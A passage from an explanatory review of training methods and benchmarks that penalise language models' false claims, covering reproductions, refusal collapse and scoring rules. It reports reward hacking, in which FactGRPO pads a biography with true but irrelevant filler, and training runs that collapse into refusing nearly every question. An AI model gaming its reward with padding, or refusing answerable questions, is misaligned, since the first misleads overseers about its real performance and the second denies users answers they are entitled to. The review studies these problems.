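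Nearly all of RLEC's lead at 30B comes from two tests of memory, SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience, where RLCR scored −0.311 and −0.173. On the other six benchmarks combined, the two methods are nearly tied. At 4B, RLCR did better on both memory tests, scoring −0.094 and −0.004. Since He and colleagues ran each method only once at each size, this reversal makes it hard to say which handles unknown facts better.

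Comparing the methods at the same coverage gives similar results. At 30B, RLEC made slightly fewer errors when every question counted equally, and RLCR made slightly fewer when every benchmark counted equally. RLEC had a clearer advantage in control, because it could reach lower coverage than RLCR when the target was high and it responded to small changes in the target. RLCR could not respond to such small changes because its model's confidence values were too coarse.

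Mohamadi and colleagues compared RLCR with their separately trained copies on MATH. They applied the threshold for each λ to RLCR's stated confidence. The last column shows by how many points per 100 problems the copy trained at the matching penalty outscored RLCR.

| λ | Threshold | RLCR right | RLCR wrong | RLCR declined | Advantage of separate copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.7% | 11.3% | 0.0% | −0.3 |
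| 1 | 0.50 | 87.3% | 7.4% | 5.3% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 80.9% | 5.8% | 13.2% | 4.4 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 80.9% | 5.8% | 13.3% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 42.7% | 2.6% | 54.7% | 18.6 |

One RLCR model did about as well as the separate copies at low penalties but much worse at λ = 10. Mohamadi and colleagues acknowledge that the two approaches would make the same decisions if the model's confidence were perfectly calibrated and its answers were the same. They attribute the gap to confidence errors near the threshold, and argue that training the decision directly is easier than first learning an accurate probability. They also argue that in long reasoning problems, a model may have to decide whether to keep working before it has an answer to rate. This second advantage should matter less for a question such as someone's date of birth.

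Part of the gap at λ = 10 comes from applying the theoretical threshold to imperfect confidence values. Raising the threshold from 0.83 to 0.91 withheld 38.2 right answers per 100 problems and avoided only 3.2 wrong ones. That is about 12 right answers lost for each error avoided, which is too many even with a 10-point penalty per error. Keeping the threshold at 0.83 would have raised RLCR's score at λ = 10 from about 17 to 23 per 100 problems, though the separate copy scored about 35. A developer can find a better threshold by testing on questions with known answers, without retraining the model.

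*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a similar step into training. Its method, CARE, takes a set of answers with stated confidences and finds the threshold that keeps as many answers as possible while no more than a chosen share r of the kept answers are wrong. It then rewards each response if its confidence is on the right side of that threshold. CARE repeats this for several values of r so that the confidence works for users with different tolerances for error.

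Here the user chooses a maximum error rate instead of a penalty. The two can lead to different decisions because an error-rate limit lets reliable answers make up for doubtful ones, while a penalty for each false claim does not. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right on each of 40 questions and a 70% chance on each of another 30. If the user accepts an error rate of 16%, the model can answer all 70, with 11 expected errors, or 15.7%. If the user instead requires 84% confidence in each answer, which corresponds to λ = 5.25, the model should decline the 30 harder questions.

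## Do the gains survive independent tests, and how should they be scored?

Researchers usually test their own training methods, using a model, benchmark and grader they chose. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five methods from other research groups, used each to train the same base model, and compared the results on the same benchmarks. They could not fully reproduce any of the published results, and no method clearly beat the base model overall.

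This result is only partly relevant to penalties for false claims, because KnowRL is the only one of the five with a fixed penalty, and its rewards correspond to λ = 2. FLAME trains on pairs of responses ranked by the share of their claims that are true, and FactAlign labels a response as good if its F1 is above the model's own average. FactGRPO is Amatya and colleagues' name for the smoothed-precision method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. FAITH estimates whether the model knows the answer, then uses the estimate to set a reward between −2 and 2. None of the five uses the additive utility, and the study does not cover ReSearch, Reinforced Hesitation or TruthRL.

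### Rebuilding the methods

Amatya and colleagues first followed each method's original set-up as closely as they could. For KnowRL, they tested the model that Ren and colleagues released. They trained the models in the table's other rows themselves.

| Method | Fixed penalty | Published result | Reproduced result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | none | biography precision 5.6 points above ordinary training | 2.6 points above |
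| FactAlign | none | F1 up 24.8 points | down 2.6 points |
| FactGRPO | none | biography precision up 21.2 points | up 1.1 points |
| KnowRL | λ = 2 | SimpleQA accuracy up from 1.9% to 4.6% | up from 2.0% to 5.7% |
| FAITH | none | precision up 1.2 points | up 0.3 points |

The large gap for FactGRPO is weak evidence against the method. Amatya and colleagues trained for 400 steps instead of about 3,700 and updated a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights. The average reward rose by only 0.014 during the run. They had predicted a gain far below the published one, and they conclude that the run shows what a tenth of the training budget achieves and does not test the method itself.

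They also cut FAITH's reinforcement learning to about a fifth of a pass through the training questions and left out its final retrieval stage. The table therefore compares their version with a published one that also lacked that stage. FAITH classed 17% to 56% of the questions in each dataset as unknown to the model, but the trained model almost never refused to answer.

The independent test of FactAlign left out the general-purpose data included in the original training. FactAlign had also reported losing its gain without this data. The released FactAlign model outperformed its starting model in a direct comparison on 190 prompts. Supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4 per response, and unsupported claims fell from 14.7 to 12.0. The additive utility at λ = 1, calculated from these averages, rises from 15.8 to 20.4. This is the clearest gain in the study, and it comes from a method with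 no explicit penalty.

When Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce FLAME's results, they found about half the published gain in factuality. They also failed to reproduce the finding that the training did not reduce helpfulness. FLAME's responses won 37.7% of comparisons with those of an ordinarily trained model, against a published 51.2%. Amatya and colleagues had to use substitutes for the unreleased reward models and a retired judge model, which may explain some of the difference.

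### KnowRL without its warm-up

KnowRL starts with supervised fine-tuning, which Ren and colleagues argue keeps the later reinforcement learning stable. The released code uses a learning rate ten times the one in their paper. Amatya and colleagues tried both learning rates with and without the supervised fine-tuning and measured refusals over the last fifth of training.

| Warm-up | Learning rate | Refusals |
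|---|---|---|
| yes | 10⁻⁵ (paper) | 0.2% |
| no | 10⁻⁵ (paper) | 96.8% |
| yes | 10⁻⁴ (released code) | 98.4% |
| no | 10⁻⁴ (released code) | 100.0% |

The warm-up was therefore necessary at the lower learning rate but not sufficient at the higher one. Amatya and colleagues also found and fixed a fault in the code that hid part of the response from the reward for factual reasoning, but the fix did not prevent the collapse.

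The stable run did not maximise KnowRL's reward either. A refusal earns 1 and a badly formatted response loses 1, so a model that refused everything would score at least 0. The stable run averaged −0.64. If that figure is the sum of the reward's terms, at most 45% of the model's answers can have been right, but answering scores better than refusing only when the chance of being right is above two-thirds. The warm-up thus prevented a collapse by keeping the model answering questions when refusing would have earned a higher reward on average.

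### Five methods on one model

For the common test, Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method. The short questions were 1,000 from SimpleQA and all 817 from TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. The long-answer tests were biographies and Alpaca-Fact, a set of requests for factual information. In the table, the columns for short questions give the percentages answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined, and the other two columns give supported and unsupported claims per response.

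| Model | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | Biographies | Alpaca-Fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4 / 15.4 / 81.2 | 41.6 / 47.6 / 10.8 | 12.0 / 15.6 | 19.9 / 9.5 |
| FLAME | 3.2 / 11.7 / 85.1 | 42.4 / 46.8 / 10.8 | 10.6 / 12.9 | 18.2 / 8.4 |
| FactAlign | 3.2 / 15.5 / 81.3 | 43.5 / 45.4 / 11.1 | 11.7 / 15.4 | 18.1 / 10.0 |
| KnowRL | 3.2 / 14.6 / 82.2 | 40.3 / 47.3 / 12.4 | 11.3 / 18.5 | 20.8 / 12.3 |
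| FactGRPO | 5.2 / 53.4 / 41.4 | 23.1 / 40.1 / 36.8 | 10.1 / 15.3 | 17.6 / 7.8 |
| FAITH | 4.9 / 95.1 / 0.0 | 17.0 / 80.1 / 2.9 | 0.4 / 0.2 | 0.1 / 0.0 |

Amatya and colleagues found two statistically significant gains over the untrained model, both on biographies and both after they had removed irrelevant claims. FactGRPO's F1 was 0.017 higher, but the gain was no longer significant when they raised the target number of claims from 20 to 23. FAITH had higher precision because it answered in a few words.

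The additive utility gives much the same result. On Alpaca-Fact at λ = 1, the untrained model scores 10.4 and no trained model scores more than 9.8. On biographies, the untrained model scores −3.6 and FLAME −2.3. FAITH scores highest, at 0.2, because a model whose claims fail more often than they pass scores higher by writing almost nothing.

Training with KnowRL's penalty of 2 had almost no visible effect. Scored with the same penalty, the KnowRL model gets −26.0 per 100 SimpleQA questions and the untrained model gets −27.4. On TruthfulQA, the scores are −54.3 and −53.6. When Amatya and colleagues applied KnowRL's own reward to both models' short answers, the trained model scored only 0.004 higher. Training had barely raised the reward it was supposed to maximise, so we can learn little from this experiment about a model that does maximise a penalised score.

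The supervised stages changed the models much more than the later stages did. FactGRPO's supervised stage cut the share of right answers on TruthfulQA from 41.6% to 23.6%, and reinforcement learning then lowered it only to 23.1%. FAITH's supervised stage, which uses short quiz answers, shortened biographies from 274 words to 3. Amatya and colleagues ran each method once, and longer training or larger models could give different results.

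Their graders were also unreliable. Two of the researchers checked 300 claims by hand. Where the two agreed, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. If those shares hold for the untrained model's biographies, the evidence supports about 17.1 claims per biography instead of 12.0, and the utility at λ = 1 becomes 6.6 instead of −3.6.

On the same assumption, VeriScore rejects about 32% of supported claims. At that error rate, the earlier formula for noisy judges implies that no claim would be worth making once λ exceeded about 2.1.

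The choice of evidence also affected the results. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the untrained model's supported claims fell from 12.0 to 5.5, and FactGRPO's precision became significantly higher than the untrained model's. Regrading TruthfulQA with another language model changed up to a third of the labels, but FactGRPO and FAITH still showed large losses.

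### True claims that do not answer the question

VeriScore gives credit for any supported claim, relevant or not. Amatya and colleagues define filler as supported claims that do not address the prompt, and they found it in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies. In an earlier FactGRPO run, they asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. The model wrote that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named three others. This response scored 0.93 on the factuality part of the reward, which requires at least 13 supported claims.

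The additive utility would also reward this padding, since an abstention followed by a dozen safe remarks about gardening earns about a dozen points, whatever the penalty for false claims. FactGRPO's bonus for winning the judge's comparison is at most 0.1, too little to offset the credit for padding.

Amatya and colleagues describe this as reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the designer wanted. Their figures show that filler raises the reward, but not that training produced more of it. Among the methods that wrote full biographies, 36% to 46% of biographies contained filler, with FactGRPO at the bottom of the range. Removing irrelevant claims lowered the number of supported claims per biography by 1.4 for the untrained model and 1.1 for FactGRPO. These counts are probably too high, because the annotators agreed with only 55% of the relevance check's "irrelevant"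 labels.

### Scores that flatter abstention

FAITH's biographies have the highest average precision in the common test, at 37.4% compared with 35.1% for the untrained model. But a typical FAITH biography contains less than one supported fact. The scoring of empty answers can matter even more. On Alpaca-Fact, FAITH's precision is 10.1% if responses without claims count as zero and 78.1% if they are excluded.

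KnowRL's published SimpleQA accuracy excludes refusals, which makes it conditional accuracy in this reference's terms. On 500 questions, it rose from 2.0% to 5.7% with the released model, but refusals rose from 10.2% to 93.0% and correct answers fell from nine to two.

Amatya and colleagues call this rise mechanical, but refusing at random would leave conditional accuracy unchanged on average. Conditional accuracy rises if the model tends to decline questions it would get wrong, even if it also withholds many right answers. The evidence for that tendency is thin here, because the model got two of its 35 attempts right, which is not clearly more than the 0.7 expected from random refusals.

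Wrong answers fell from 440 to 33, so a penalised score still improves greatly, from −86.2 to −6.2 per 100 questions at λ = 1. Declining nearly everything is sensible for a model that knows almost none of the answers. The published accuracy figure is misleading because it makes this extra caution look like extra knowledge.

The wrong-answer rate has the opposite fault because even random refusals lower it. The next table shows three imaginary models on 100 questions. Each pair ties on one measure despite very different results.

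| Model | Right / wrong / declined | Coverage | Conditional accuracy | Wrong-answer rate | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 / 20 / 20 | 80% | 75% | 20% | 40 | −20 |
| B | 15 / 5 / 80 | 20% | 75% | 5% | 10 | −5 |
| C | 75 / 5 / 20 | 80% | 94% | 5% | 70 | 55 |

If every answer is either right or wrong, the wrong-answer rate equals coverage times one minus conditional accuracy, so any two of these measures determine the third. Reporting only one can hide a loss of right answers or a large number of errors. For long answers, Amatya and colleagues recommend reporting claim counts and abstention rates alongside a score that accounts for relevance.

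### A benchmark that charges for errors

Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks language models, built a penalty into its AA-Omniscience benchmark. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. As Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) explain in *AA-Omniscience*, its index is

100 · (right − wrong) / (all questions).

A wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, so λ is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. A partly right answer scores 0, like an abstention. The prompt includes a statement that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but it does not include the penalty.

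Only three of the 36 models in the first test scored above 0, led by Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but answered about 49% of the questions wrongly, so its score is near −10.

Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get fully right. This measure can mislead too. It makes Claude 4.5 Haiku, at 26%, look much more reliable than Grok 4, at 64%, although Haiku knew far fewer answers and a smaller share of the answers it gave were right (about 42%, compared with 50% for Grok 4, leaving aside partly right answers). In a later table on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, has the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, most likely because it declined nearly all the questions it could not get right.

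Index scores on the original questions rose quickly. Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with 13, and The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributes this mainly to its accuracy. GPT-5.5 was later the most accurate model, at 57%, but Artificial Analysis ranked it third with a score of 20, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 33. GPT-6 Astra eventually reached 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 43.

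Much of this progress came from answering more questions correctly rather than declining more of them. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% right and about 31% wrong, while Fable 5.1 got 67% right and about 24% wrong. Fable 5.1 has the worse hallucination rate, at about 73% compared with 49%. Readers cannot tell from either set of figures whether a developer trained on a penalised score.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience v1.1* without the questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not comparable with the older ones. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, which together with its score implies about 22% wrong answers. Carbon's score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply about 59% right and 5% wrong. The next table shows the scores of both models at other penalties.

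| Penalty λ | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | **68** |
| 0.5 | 56 | **57** |
| 1 | **54** | 46 |
| 3 | **45** | 2 |
| 9 | **17** | −130 |

Fable 5.1 ranks higher only if the penalty is below about 0.5. The comparison assumes that each model would answer the same questions whatever the penalty, but a model that adjusted to the penalty would change which questions it answered.

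The company's overall ranking does not use this index. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, AA-Omniscience counts for 15% of its Intelligence Index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for one minus the hallucination rate. That combination can discourage a model from giving right answers. Suppose a model gets 68 of 100 questions right, gets 22 wrong and declines 10, which is close to Fable 5.1's result. Its hallucination rate is 22/32, or 68.8%, and it earns

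0.10 × 68 + 0.05 × 31.2 = 8.36 points.

If it then answers one of the declined questions correctly, the hallucination rate rises to 22/31 (71.0%) because the denominator shrinks. The total falls slightly, to 8.35. This model therefore gains nothing by answering another declined question, even if it is certain of the answer. For a model with Carbon's results, answering is worthwhile under the same formula when confidence is above about 0.58. The implied threshold thus depends on the model's other answers, as it does under smoothed precision.

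### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks include their scoring rule with each question, which they call an open rubric. For λ = 1, a right answer would earn 1 point and a wrong one would lose 1, and the instructions would advise the model to abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. For λ = 0, they would tell it to make its best guess. The same questions can then test accuracy and restraint without penalising a model for misjudging the scoring rule.

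They want to add these instructions to established benchmarks instead of creating more hallucination tests, because such tests rarely appear on leaderboards and the many accuracy scores there would still reward guessing. AA-Omniscience is an exception, since it counts towards a widely read index, but its prompt doesn't state the penalty. A model that reasonably took the prompt to require 75% confidence would decline questions it had a 60% chance of answering correctly, and would lose points as a result.

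To test whether open rubrics would change developers' incentives, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple way of reducing false answers in the four models they had tested for overconfidence on SimpleQA. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained if they didn't. Under the usual instructions, this reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who cared about accuracy would reject it. With open rubrics, it improved every model's score at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9.

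The result at a penalty of 0 comes from a modified procedure, in which the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained. The method also needs three model calls per question instead of one, and Kalai and colleagues did not adjust for the extra calls. Their experiment shows which technique a developer would choose under each score, but it does not show the effect of training on open rubrics.

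### Who should set the penalty?

A benchmark with one fixed penalty is easy to read, but someone has to choose the penalty. Jackson and colleagues chose 1 and acknowledge a drawback: a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth of 36. They suggest that a future version could use 0.5, which would lower the confidence needed to justify answering from one-half to one-third. But this high rank is a fault only if a penalty of 1 overstates the harm of an error. If an error does as much harm as a correct answer does good, most of the models they tested were worse than a model that answers nothing.

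Kalai and colleagues object to any universal threshold. They consider 50% arguably better than the 0% of ordinary accuracy, but not suitable everywhere. OpenAI's guidance for its models ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, which is consistent with any positive penalty λ. A benchmark can state its penalty in an open rubric and can use several penalties, but a developer still has to decide how the model behaves when nobody states one.

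With RLEC, He and colleagues let the user choose the target. This suits a hospital or a law firm that can estimate how much harm a mistake would do. Few people asking casual questions are likely to state a target, so the developer's default still matters for them.

High targets can also deprive users of many right answers. Judging from RLEC's average coverage and conditional accuracy, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 removed about 14 right answers and 16 wrong ones per 100 questions. That is a good trade for someone who loses nine times as much from an error as they gain from a right answer, but a poor one for someone who can easily spot mistakes.

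Jackson and colleagues describe a model that declines every question as having a neutral effect, but abstaining can also set the user back, as in the earlier example of minutes saved and lost. Even a modest penalty for abstaining can change a ranking. On AA-Omniscience v1.1, Carbon gave no fully right or wrong answer to about 37% of the questions, compared with about 10% for Fable 5.1. With a penalty of 1 for errors, Fable 5.1 overtakes Carbon once the penalty for each of those questions exceeds about 0.3 of the value of a right answer.

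Penalising every abstention also penalises a model for declining questions it cannot answer. A benchmark can separate these abstentions from needless ones by asking each question twice, once with a penalty for wrong answers and once without. Right answers that appear only without the penalty are ones the model withheld, apart from a few lucky guesses. If the model withholds many answers, and a larger share of them are right than the stated threshold requires, it is too cautious for that penalty.
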